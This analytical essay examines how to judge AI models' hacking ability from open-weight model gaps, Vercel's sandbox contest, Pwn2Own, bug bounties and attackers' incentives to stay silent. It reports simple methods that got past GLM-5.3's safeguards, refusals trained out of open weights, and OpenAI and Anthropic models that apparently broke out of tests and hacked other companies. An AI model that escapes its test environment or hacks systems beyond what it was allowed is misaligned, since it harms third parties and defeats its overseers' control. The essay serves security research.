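An entrant can avoid the providers' limits by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own or rented computers. The developer can't monitor these copies or ban their users, who can often train away the model's refusals. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a safety group's tests.

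Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that its successor, GLM-5.3, can build complete exploits on its own. They used simple methods that got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the comparison, but the US government's AI testing centre also assessed GLM-5.3 and ranked it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

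In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trail the best closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, but on a simulated company network it got only as far as one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI regarded the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks to test on.

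Barry reached a similar figure for the research group Epoch AI in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the group's index of hacking ability. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) place this just below the April scores of GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165), and well below the leaders' 171. They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

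AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the newest estimate. On three new simulated networks with stronger security, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June to a small group of defenders. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Kimi's weights became public in early November, about five months after Mythos 5's release, and AISI concludes that this gap has broadly held since July.

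Some estimates are smaller because they measure general ability rather than hacking. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because Raschka was counting back from a later date, though Kimi hadn't changed. Any such figure also excludes models that the laboratories haven't released.

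In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Tom Uren agrees with Western cyber agencies' warning that strong hacking models can no longer be kept from criminals. He is right about last spring's models, but models have improved quickly in the five months since. GPT-6.2 Astra has now completed AISI's hardest network, which Kimi K3.1 Pro could not complete.

For many targets an older model may be good enough, and it is often cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, which didn't get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet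 sent to users, so it skipped the harder step of finding the flaws, which live contests and wallet dares usually require.

Open weights also make the closing date of a challenge more important. If open models stay about five months behind the restricted ones, honest entrants in a one-week contest who lack a provider's consent can use only the level of hacking ability that restricted models had about five months earlier. In a contest that stays open for six months, they will eventually be able to download a model about as good as the ones the laboratories were restricting when it began, though they will still need the target's permission to use it.

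## How much of a win belongs to the model

An entrant with a capable model and permission to attack may still do most of the work by hand, so the AI's share of the credit for a win can range from almost none to nearly all. Vercel's sandbox contest is a useful case because the winner of its most serious award used an AI model and then described how the work was divided between them.

### Vercel's terms

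Vercel (2026) took entries through HackerOne from 18 August to 1 September. Its sandbox runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, on a physical host shared with other customers. Entrants could win by breaking out of the virtual machine or defeating the firewall that limits where the code can connect. Taking full control of one's own virtual machine earned nothing, because Vercel assumes that hostile code can already do that.

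Awards ran from $1,000 for a minor flaw to $50,000 for one that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Vercel would pay only for flaws that entrants demonstrated live, not for those they had merely spotted in the code, because "we need to see the boundary break".

The advertised $1 million was a limit on total payments. Vercel rated one report as critical, which could earn at most $50,000. Using up the rest of the pool would have taken 38 reports at the next severity level, each paid at the top rate. An advertised sum can mean different things even for the same sponsor. In an earlier contest to get past its web firewall, Vercel did pay researchers $1 million, according to its *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell*.

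Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, hoped to learn about leading models from the sandbox contest, and The Stack quotes him promising to share the findings. But in its announcement, Vercel asked entrants only to prove that they had broken out, not to document how they had found a way to do it.

Vercel had one idea that could have produced such a record. Before the contest, its chief technology officer wrote in *Everything hackable will get hacked* that the company would cover AI costs for researchers whose reports it accepted, if they used AI Gateway, its service for reaching different companies' models. The gateway's logs could then have shown which models the successful entrants used and how much computing they bought. They wouldn't have covered models used any other way, and the announcement of the contest terms didn't repeat the offer.

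### The one critical finding

Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Vercel's hosts. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) distinguishes what he showed on Vercel's live service from what he showed in his own lab.

On the live service, code inside a sandbox could keep reading small pieces of the host's memory. The leak is serious because a shared host handles many customers' work. But Vercel said that no report in the contest showed anyone reading a customer's files, secrets or application data.

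Yibelo went much further on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. He crashed the host, and also broke out of the virtual machine and took full control of the host. He stressed that he was not claiming to have done this on any company's live systems.

Hackers did not take over Vercel's servers, but the live leak does not show the full extent of the danger. A responsible researcher had good reason to attempt the takeover only on a laboratory copy, because a crash on the live service would have taken down every sandbox on that host. The laboratory result is strong evidence about Linux and somewhat weaker evidence about Vercel, whose systems might have differed from the copy in some important way.

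Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Rauch confirmed the finding on 3 October, more than a month after the contest closed. Anyone who judged the result on closing day would have missed the contest's most important report. Firerun also cites another outlet's report that Vercel paid $50,000. Rauch at first placed the flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, but later accounts place it in the host's networking code. If a sponsor's first announcement can name the wrong component, readers should be at least as careful with early claims about who, or what, found the flaw.

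### What the people did

Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that "Humans led the research". In his account, people framed the hard questions, built the workflows and directed the investigation, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the main "reasoning engine", read source code, explored possible attacks and challenged assumptions. He told The Hacker News that his team also challenged the model's findings and tested the interesting ones on machines the team controlled.

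The firm ran the model in an experimental harness called Omega-Pwn, which recorded hypotheses and failed experiments so that work could continue over long sessions. It also let several investigations run at once. Yibelo says they found the underlying weakness within three days. It looked like a memory leak at first, and they later turned it into a full escape.

The team had already researched flaws in KVM, and it began this project with the idea that a sandbox might fail outside the virtual machine software, in the many other parts of the host that a customer's code can reach. That idea was right, so a few sentences of direction from an experienced person could have mattered more than days of reading by the model. But Sol may have done the reading needed to get from a vague idea to a real flaw, and a list of roles isn't enough to tell which contribution was harder to replace.

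pwn.ai sells penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a customer's systems, so it has an interest in how people remember this win. The most self-serving part of Yibelo's account is the claim that Omega-Pwn allowed longer research than traditional harnesses. To support it, someone would have to give the same people and the same model an ordinary harness and see how far they got. His statement that people led the work is easier to believe, because a firm with "ai" in its name might have got more attention by saying that the machine did it alone. But a firm that sells expertise also benefits from saying that experts are needed.

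The evidence for the flaw doesn't come only from pwn.ai. Vercel confirmed the leak, the kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and Linux now contains a fix. But none of this verifies pwn.ai's account of how much of the work the model did. Vercel would have discovered a false claim about the flaw when it tried to reproduce it, but reproducing a flaw doesn't show who did the work, so a false claim about that could go undetected indefinitely.

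### Four levels of attribution

It helps to sort wins by how much people contributed after the work began. The boundaries are rough, particularly between the middle two levels.

| Level | What people did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Chose the target, set up the agent and checked the result | OpenAI's scan of the Linux kernel |
| Model steered by experts | Also chose lines of inquiry and rejected bad ones as the work went on | pwn.ai's finding, by its own account |
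| Experts with some help | Found the flaw themselves and used a model for smaller jobs, such as explaining code | A veteran who asks a chatbot to tidy up a finished exploit |
| Unknown | Nobody has published a reliable account | An anonymous person who empties a wallet |

The first example comes from November 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that agents running an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and built a working exploit for each. The scan cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 a flaw. "Alone" still allows for some human involvement here, since someone at OpenAI decided to scan Linux and paid for it. But people can't have guided the agents by hand through 948 exploits the way Yibelo's team guided Sol through one.

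Both results concern the Linux kernel, but the flaws in OpenAI's scan let someone with limited access to a machine take full control of it, whereas Vercel's entrants started with full control of a virtual machine and had to get out of it. The scan therefore doesn't prove that the OpenAI model could have won Vercel's top award unaided, though it is a reason not to assume that the next such win will need as much steering as pwn.ai says this one did.

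A win at the first level supports the claim that models can attack alone. pwn.ai's win is good evidence that models help experts, because the target was a hardened commercial product in which Yibelo found no misconfiguration. It is weak evidence that novices can now do such things, since a novice wouldn't have known which of Sol's ideas to reject.

Most wins start out classified as "unknown", and a winner's failure to mention AI isn't enough to reclassify one as "no AI". An expert's win also shouldn't be credited to AI just because the expert used a chatbot. If nobody knows how the winner did it, the win is still some evidence that a capable model exists, but only as much as the calculation for unattributed wins supports.

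Some headlines mention AI in another role, as a possible user of a flaw. In October, the security startup AIR announced a different weakness in Vercel's sandbox, this time in its network filter. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how an agent could use the weakness to send data where it shouldn't. The headline is not evidence that an agent found the flaw or had ever used it.

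### Work done and difference made

The levels describe who did the work, while the model's share is the part of a success that would not have happened without the model. If a model writes every line of an exploit that the experts would have written themselves before the deadline, its share is zero. A single suggestion in a month of human work could give the model a share close to 100%, if nobody would have thought of it otherwise.

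Let p be the chance that a team wins with the model, and q the chance that the same team would win without it. If the model never ruins an attempt that would have worked, then

model's share of wins = (p − q) / p

Suppose a team of experts has a 20% chance of breaking a sandbox in two weeks without a model and a 50% chance with one (these numbers are invented). The model's share of the win is then (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5, or 60%. If 100 such teams entered with models, about 50 would win, and about 30 of those would have lost without one.

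The same calculation works for the experts. If the model alone would win 10% of the time, the experts' share is (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.5, or 80%. The two shares add up to 140% because many of the wins need both the experts and the model, and each gets full credit for those. A statement such as "AI did 60% of the hack" therefore has no clear meaning. The 60% is the fraction of wins that would disappear without the model, and the experts' share is not simply the remaining 40%.

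The share also depends on the deadline. Suppose the same experts had six months, and would win 60% of the time without a model and 70% with one. The model's share falls to 14%, though it may be doing the same work. In a short contest, saving time can decide whether a team wins. If pwn.ai's team would have found the flaw without Sol, but in October, then the model gets full credit for the contest win but not for the discovery. The model's share of the discovery matters more when assessing the risk from a criminal with no deadline. For a defender trying to fix flaws before anyone uses them, the time saved may be what matters most.

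A single win doesn't reveal any of these quantities. A winner can describe what happened with the model, but q depends on what would have happened without it, and even an honest winner can only guess at that. People who have spent three days working with a model may also find it hard to remember which ideas were theirs.

### Taking one side away

Estimating the model's share of a win requires repeating the task without the people or without the model. Vercel came close to doing this by accident. Before the contest, its chief technology officer asked Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to break out of the sandbox. The model mapped the parts of the system it could reach, built a copy to test its ideas and wrote a testing program, but it didn't escape. Weeks later, experts using GPT-5.6 Sol found a way to read the host's memory.

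It isn't clear that the experts made the difference, because too much else had changed. Sol is a different model, and Vercel's own officer called it much smarter than Kimi K3. pwn.ai also used its own harness and may have spent far more time and computing. Any one of these could account for the result. The officer nonetheless wrote that Kimi's approach would lead to a successful exploit "given the right vulnerable surface". The contest later showed that such a surface existed, at least in the networking code, so a lack of vulnerabilities can't explain Kimi's failure.

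A better comparison is still possible. Linux's developers keep old versions, so a tester could give GPT-5.6 Sol the unfixed kernel and a harness like pwn.ai's, offer no guidance, and run it many times. If Sol found the flaw in half the runs, the experts' steering would look much less important. The tester would have to cut the model off from the internet, where the answer is now public. The answer may also be in the training data of any model trained after October 2026, which is a reason to run the comparison soon.

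The experts' side is harder to repeat. Yibelo's team can't forget the flaw and look for it again without Sol. A repeat would need other experts of similar skill, and a handful of them searching for one flaw would still give a very uncertain estimate.

CTFs suit this kind of comparison better because they have many tasks, and the organisers know that each can be solved. The organisers could have some players work through a model, record every exchange, and run agents alone on the same tasks. In NeuroGrid, people supervised the agents, so the scoreboard couldn't separate human steering from the agents' own ability.

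In a hypothetical 20-task event, agents working alone solve 12 tasks, and players with a model solve 15, including 11 of the agents' 12. The players solve four tasks that the agents couldn't, so people probably contributed something necessary on those. The players also miss one task that an agent solved alone, perhaps because they gave up on it or steered the model away from the answer.

The recorded exchanges are most useful for the 11 tasks that both groups solved. A scoreboard would give the same points to a player who pasted in the task and submitted the model's answer unchanged and to one who corrected the model five times before it made progress. The exchanges let us put the first solve in the "model alone" row and the second in the row below.

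Logs and agent results still aren't enough to measure the model's share of a win, because neither shows what the players would have solved without help. To find that out, the organisers would have to randomly assign some players to compete unassisted. Logs also omit any help a player gets from a second chatbot on a phone. Each agent should attempt each task several times, because a human partner is unnecessary only if the agent succeeds reliably.

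### What 47 zero-days at Pwn2Own leave open

Wins at Pwn2Own, the live exploit contest, are about as certain as they can be, but the contest's totals contain almost no information about how much AI contributed to them.

The Berlin event ran from 14 to 16 May 2026. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the organisers paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days. The Taiwanese team DEVCORE won $505,000, or 39% of the total. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 results* (securitypointbreak, 2026) lists 29 zero-days and $1,078,750 in payouts for the previous year's Berlin event.

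The number of flaws rose by 62% while the prize money rose by only 20%, so the average payment fell from about $37,200 to $27,600. This is roughly what one would expect if AI had made flaws easier to find, but also if the organisers had added easier targets with smaller prizes, or if more teams had come. A good year for DEVCORE, the team that won 39% of the money, could also shift the totals by itself.

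We can't use the 18 additional flaws to estimate AI's contribution, or even to set an upper or lower limit on it. Some contestants may already have used models in 2025, so the earlier figure may include AI's help too. Software makers also use AI, and if they fixed many flaws before the contest, contestants had fewer left to find. The total might have been higher than 47 if nobody on either side had used a model. Even if the total stayed the same from one year to the next, AI could have had a large effect on both attack and defence.

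The results by day show how much the choice of target matters. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day One Results* (2026) records $523,000 for 24 zero-days, or about $21,800 each. On the third day, by securitypointbreak's figures, eight zero-days earned $389,500, or about $48,700 each. The schedule put different attacks on different days, so this difference is not evidence that AI's usefulness changed.

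Pwn2Own also has AI categories, in which AI products are the targets. Trend Micro (2026), whose Zero Day Initiative organises the event, counts 13 possible targets in these categories. Some are ordinary software that AI systems rely on. In the first AI category, in 2025, entrants found flaws in Redis, a database, and in an Nvidia toolkit.

One contestant in 2026 tried to break OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and couldn't get the exploit working within the time allowed. That failure is only weak evidence that Codex is secure, because a sound attack can fail on stage for mundane reasons, and the organisers' result doesn't show whether the attack was flawed or the contestant was unlucky.

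The organisers could learn much more by asking each winner, in confidence, which models they used and for what. Winners already hand over the technical details of their attacks, and a few more questions would take minutes. Their answers would be self-reported and have the same weaknesses as Yibelo's account, but 47 such accounts would be better evidence than one.

### Counting reports that nobody has checked

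Bug bounties have the largest numbers and are the easiest to misread. Around the end of September 2026, Google stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its bounty programme for open-source software. Jeffrey Martin recounts in *Google stopped paying for tails* (2026) that Google had seen a significant rise in automated submissions and judged the "vast majority" of them invalid. Google plans to give an update in early 2027.

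Daniel Stenberg had already ended cURL's cash rewards in January 2026, according to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Sophos, a security company that runs its own bounty, says the proportion of valid reports has always been fairly low and that AI has made the problem dramatically worse. Its staff have to weed out duplicates, out-of-scope reports, and reports of flaws that don't exist or have already been disclosed.

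Suppose a programme used to receive 1,000 reports a year, of which 100 were valid. After people start using AI tools, it receives 5,000, of which 100 are valid. (These numbers are invented.) AI has added 4,000 invalid reports and no valid ones, but someone who counted submissions would say that it had increased the discovery of flaws fivefold. If each invalid report takes half an hour to reject, the extra 4,000 take the company 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person.

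The flood of reports can even reduce the number of flaws that a company confirms. If its staff have time to check only 2,000 of the 5,000 reports, picked at random, they will find about 40 of the 100 real flaws. The confirmed total falls by 60%, even though the bug hunters are as skilled as before. If AI had also doubled the number of real flaws among the reports, to 200, the staff would confirm about 80, down from 100, and someone who looked only at confirmed flaws would think that AI had made bug hunters worse.

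A count of submissions therefore doesn't measure AI hacking ability, and a count of confirmed flaws has to be read alongside the number of reports the staff could check. While it lasts, Google's pause explains a lack of new awards for those product flaws, so the lack is not evidence that the software has become safer or that the models have stopped finding flaws.

Payments are better evidence than submissions, since a company has normally checked what it pays for. *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers, an average of about $35,600 each. Abdullahi links the record to AI-assisted reporting and growing participation. The total doesn't show how much each contributed, and higher rewards for the same flaws would also raise it. Still, a record total makes the rise in reporting hard to dismiss as all junk.

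The rate of false reports depends partly on what users check before submitting, so a high rate doesn't show that the models are bad at finding flaws either. Suppose a model produces 49 false findings for every real one. An expert tests all 50 on their own machine and submits only the real one, while a careless user submits all 50. The model has performed identically in both cases, but the second company receives 49 false reports that the first does not. Yibelo's description of his team's work includes this sort of checking, so at least part of Sol's apparent accuracy came from the team.

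Martin concludes that reports have become a commodity and that what matters now is confirming and fixing flaws. This conclusion suits him because he works for Xint, which sells security software, but the experience of Google and Sophos supports it. If an agent could reliably test its own findings, the user's carelessness would matter much less. This already seems to be happening, since each of the 948 flaws found in OpenAI's kernel scan came with a working exploit, a far more demanding standard than a written report.

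Vercel required a live demonstration, so entrants had to check their own findings, and someone with 49 imaginary flaws couldn't collect on any of them. But the rule also shuts out people who have found a real flaw and can't finish the attack. An amateur with a safeguarded model may describe a real way out of the sandbox and earn nothing, even though a professional with fewer restrictions would get paid for the same discovery.

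## Why a successful attacker may stay silent

Yibelo's team reported its Linux flaw to Vercel and received an award. If the team had sold the flaw or kept it secret, the contest would have ended without a critical finding, and onlookers might have concluded that leading models couldn't break the sandbox. In the invented examples, 70% of successful attackers claimed the win in the loose dare and 95% in the tight challenge. The real share depends on what else a person can do with a working attack.

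### Five uses for a working attack

| Choice | What the attacker gains | What the attacker loses or risks | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim the prize | The prize and public credit | The maker fixes the flaw, so the attack stops working | That somebody won, usually soon |
| Report it privately | A bounty, and sometimes credit later | The attack stops working, and the owner may pay little or nothing | Nothing until the finder or the owner publishes |
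| Sell it | A broker's price, often well above the bounty | Public credit, and possibly prison if the sale is illegal | Usually nothing |
| Use it | Money or secrets taken from victims | Prison | Perhaps that a break-in happened, but rarely how |
| Keep it | The freedom to decide later | Most of its value, if somebody else finds the flaw | Nothing |

Apple and brokers that buy exploits both publish prices for iPhone exploits. In November 2025, Apple raised its top bounty to $2 million for an attack that takes over a phone without its owner touching anything. Bonuses can take the total above $5 million. Crowdfense, a broker, has offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits, according to SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. That is 2.5 to 3.5 times Apple's top bounty before bonuses.

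The choice is closer once the seller allows for what can go wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Apple accepts the attack for the full $2 million, and that public credit is worth another $300,000 to the finder's career. Reporting to Apple is then worth $2.1 million. Suppose also that a $6 million sale has a 50% chance of going through, and carries a 5% chance of legal trouble that would cost the seller $10 million. Selling is worth $3 million minus $500,000, or $2.5 million. If the chance of completing the sale falls to 40%, selling is worth $1.9 million and Apple's offer is better. (The prices are real, but the probabilities and the costs of credit and legal trouble are invented.)

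The gap is much wider for Google's Chrome browser. Google pays up to $250,000 for a complete attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*, while Crowdfense has offered up to $3 million. Under the first set of assumptions, selling is worth $1 million and reporting about $525,000. A person who cared only about money would report the iPhone attack if the sale looked risky, but would probably sell the Chrome attack even then.

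Brokers' advertised prices are upper limits, and sellers may get far less. SecurityWeek reports that the Russian broker Operation Zero has advertised prices as high as $20 million. Peter Williams, a former executive at the defence contractor Trenchant, sold it several of his employer's hacking tools for "up to $4m" in cryptocurrency, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days*. A US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that at least two of the tools cost Trenchant about $35 million, and that the US Treasury has sanctioned Operation Zero. Williams stole the tools, so his sentence is weak evidence of the risk to researchers who sell their own discoveries to a lawful buyer.

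An attacker who keeps an exploit is betting that nobody else will find the same flaw. *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026), by the offensive security firm Margin Research, describes exploits as weapons with "an indeterminate expiration date". An exploit can still work after the flaw becomes public, because many system owners are slow to install fixes, but using it becomes riskier.

Suppose an exploit is worth $100,000 a month to its holder, and each month there is a 10% chance that someone else finds the flaw and ends its usefulness. The holder can expect to make about $1 million in total. If the monthly chance rises to 20%, that falls to $500,000, and a $600,000 bounty becomes the better choice. AI may be raising this chance. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities doubled in 2026. This makes hoarding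 riskier and gives holders a reason to claim a reward while they can, though it doesn't mean that every secret flaw is twice as likely to come out.

### $6,500 for access to OpenAI's code

Private reports can pay very little compared with what the finder could have done. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers at Hacktron, a security company that sells AI-based testing, took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July 2026 with help from Claude models. They could then reach OpenAI's internal code through these accounts. To prove it without reading anything sensitive, they used an employee's account to propose a harmless change to the company's main code repository, then stopped testing.

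The team reached the internal code less than 72 hours after its first discovery. Anyone who logged in to OpenAI's help forum could also have lost control of their ChatGPT account, and many people connect those accounts to their email, Slack and GitHub.

OpenAI fixed its side of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid the team $6,500 on 1 September. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the team had spent under $3,000 on AI tokens. That left at least $3,500 for three people's work, which at Schneier's rate of $125 an hour pays for 28 hours, or just over nine hours each. Nobody publishes a price for access to OpenAI's code, but a rival company or a foreign intelligence service would surely have valued it at far more than $6,500.

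OpenAI told the researchers that its bounty excluded the forum, which another company hosts, and that the award was only for the flaw on OpenAI's own side. This is reasonable, because OpenAI can't authorise attacks on another company. But it also means that the researchers took a legal risk by reporting what they had done. Someone more cautious in their position might have said nothing, even with no wish to sell or use the access.

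Hacktron also had more to gain than the bounty. Its detailed account attracted press coverage, which is good advertising for a company that sells security testing. For a freelancer with nothing to sell, the $6,500 alone would have had to be attractive enough.

Google now pays less for private reports of ordinary flaws. SecurityWeek reports that it cut the basic reward for a common type of Chrome flaw to $500 and that some Chrome rewards are now a tenth of what they were. Google still expects to pay out more in 2026 than its record $17.1 million in 2025, and it raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million. People with the most valuable attacks therefore have more reason to report them than before.

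### Who gains from silence

Criminals have the simplest reason to stay silent, because claiming credit for a crime creates evidence against them. They may also pass up a prize to protect a larger theft. If someone found a way into BitGo that reached clients' coins as well as Belshe's wallet, taking his 100 bitcoin would warn the company, which might then close the way in. Extortion gangs advertise their victims to press them into paying, but they have little reason to explain how they got in or which AI model they used.

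Intelligence agencies want to keep their access to targets' systems. An agency that claimed a $50,000 prize would lose a way to spy on its targets in exchange for money that would mean nothing to it. SecurityWeek notes that brokers like Operation Zero typically sell exploits to governments or private organisations without telling the software's maker. The attackers behind the large 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude did not announce it. It became public because Anthropic detected suspicious activity and published its findings, as Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude* recounts.

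Some security firms earn their income by keeping secrets. Fortune (2016) described how Exodus Intelligence paid researchers high prices for exploits and offered a possible quarterly bonus for keeping quiet. A firm may also want to protect a method that finds many flaws. If publishing one attack would let competitors copy the method, the firm might skip a contest that required full details, or submit the attack that reveals the least.

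An AI laboratory that won a cash challenge would invite trouble from governments. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and that the Trump administration had earlier placed temporary restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their technology from US adversaries. Two members of Congress cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Jon Small in *Entrepreneur*. If Anthropic had then deliberately emptied a financial company's wallet, it would have gained a few million dollars at most and given its critics a much stronger example than OpenAI's breach.

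Anthropic and OpenAI both publish impressive hacking results from tests they control, and both disclosed the summer's accidents themselves. Even so, Anthropic's silence about Belshe's dare is weak evidence about what Claude can do.

A laboratory can also stay silent because it doesn't know its model succeeded. The earliest of Anthropic's three intrusions happened in April, but the company didn't discover it until July, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

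### The team that gave up the prize

Contest terms can silence people who want to talk. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music companies, offered the public $10,000 for breaking each of six technologies for controlling song copying. Four were watermarks, changes to a recording that listeners can't hear but a player can detect. Entrants had about three weeks to make a watermark undetectable while keeping the sound intact, and an automatic checker told them whether they had succeeded.

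A team led by Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten defeated all four watermarks by the checker's standard. *Reading Between the Lines*, the team's paper by Scott Craver, McGregor and colleagues, explains that to collect any money they would have had to sign away all rights to discuss their findings. They gave up the payment instead. Craver wrote at the time that they had no interest in the prize money and that the contest's second phase had no scientific value for them.

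SDMI and Felten's team reported different results. BetaNews' *SDMI Says At Least Three Technologies Survived Hacker Test* (2000) quotes SDMI's director as saying that three of the six technologies had apparently not been successfully attacked. Felten's team had passed the checker on four of the six, so it must have passed on at least one of those three. SDMI held listening tests after the three weeks, so the disagreement may have been partly about sound quality. But the team had also declined to enter the second phase, as Linux Today's *Hacker research team disputes 'hack SDMI' results* notes, and SDMI said that nearly all of the 447 entries had failed. Schneier (2001), in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied*, used the dispute to ask why anyone should trust the technologies that SDMI still considered unbroken.

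The team faced a legal threat over publishing its paper even though it had given up the prize. An academic workshop accepted the paper, and Wallach (2001), one of its authors, said in a sworn statement that "we assumed the story was over". Two weeks before publication, Felten received a letter from Matthew Oppenheim, a senior lawyer at the record companies' trade association and SDMI's secretary. Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, argued that publishing would break the agreement entrants had accepted when they downloaded the music. He warned that it could also expose the team to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law against defeating copy protection. He asked Felten to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed, and sent copies of the letter to the workshop's chair and to Princeton officials.

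The team withdrew the paper from the workshop, according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, and presented it at another conference that August. Its members had university lawyers to consult and academic careers that rewarded publication. An amateur who received such a letter might well have dropped the matter, leaving SDMI's count as the only public record. Anyone interpreting an unclaimed prize should therefore check whether winners had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

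### When silence is only a delay

Responsible researchers usually give the maker time to fix a flaw before they publish it. At Pwn2Own, makers get 90 days before the organiser publishes technical details. For flaws shown in Berlin in May 2026, that period ended in mid-August. But the organiser announces each win the same day, so outsiders have to wait only to learn how the attack worked.

A successful attack that is reported privately can stay hidden from the public for weeks. Hacktron published its account 50 days after entering OpenAI's systems, and Vercel confirmed the critical flaw from its contest more than a month after the contest closed. The finder may even be paid before the public learns of the attack, because Apple now approves some awards as soon as it has verified the attack, without waiting for a fix.

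The date someone checks for winners can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose that in the invented tight challenge, only 20% of successful entrants have made their wins public by closing day, and 95% have three months later. If no win is public on closing day, a reader should lower a 50% belief in a capable model only to about 47%. If there is still none after three months, the belief should fall to about 34%. A reader should wait at least until the usual disclosure period is over before counting an unclaimed prize as evidence.

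Criminals and intelligence agencies have no set date for revealing a successful attack. They may stay silent until the flaw has lost its value or somebody else exposes them, so their absence from the winners' list isn't evidence about whether they succeeded, however long we wait.

### Firms with a reason to talk

Companies that sell AI hacking tools have the opposite incentive, because a public win brings in customers. Few of them will advertise a month in which their product found nothing. If ten such companies tried the same target and one succeeded, the public would probably hear only from that one.

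The best-known example is XBOW, a company whose AI system of the same name hunts for flaws in websites. In 2025 it reached first place in HackerOne's US ranking of bug hunters, ahead of thousands of people. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* describes the system as fully autonomous, and the company deserves credit for publishing more about its failures than most competitors do. It submitted nearly 1,060 reports, with these outcomes at the time:

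| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 130 |
| Accepted as real but not yet fixed | 303 |
| Already reported by somebody else | 208 |
| Classed as information only | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Of the 886 reports with a decision, companies had accepted 433, or 49%. The other half were not necessarily false, because a duplicate is normally a real flaw that someone else found first, and XBOW says that many of the "information only" reports described types of flaw that the programme's rules excluded. But XBOW also claims in the same post that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners", which is inconsistent with its own figures.

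People also helped XBOW more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They helped work out which targets the rules allowed, though one programme still removed XBOW for breaking its ban on automatic scanners. The company's security team also reviewed each finding before submission, as HackerOne's policy on automated tools required. XBOW doesn't publish how many findings the reviewers rejected, so it is unclear how much their judgement contributed to its top ranking. Their contribution would be small if they approved 1,060 out of 1,100 findings, but large if they approved 1,060 out of 5,000.

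XBOW's automatic checks had already removed some false findings before people saw them. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who led the work, warned an audience "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability", according to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, and argued for checks that don't use AI. XBOW wrote in its post that some of its checks did use a language model. The reports that companies received contained far fewer false findings than the model's raw output.

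A ranking based on total success is also a poor measure of success per attempt. XBOW could scan thousands of websites at once and used a scoring system to choose the most promising. Suppose it scanned 10,000 sites to get its 433 accepted reports, while a person got five from 20 sites. (Only the 433 is a real figure.) XBOW would have about four accepted reports per hundred sites and the person 25, but XBOW would still rank far higher. The total is the better guide to the danger of mass attacks on weak websites, but a poor guide to the danger facing one well-defended company.

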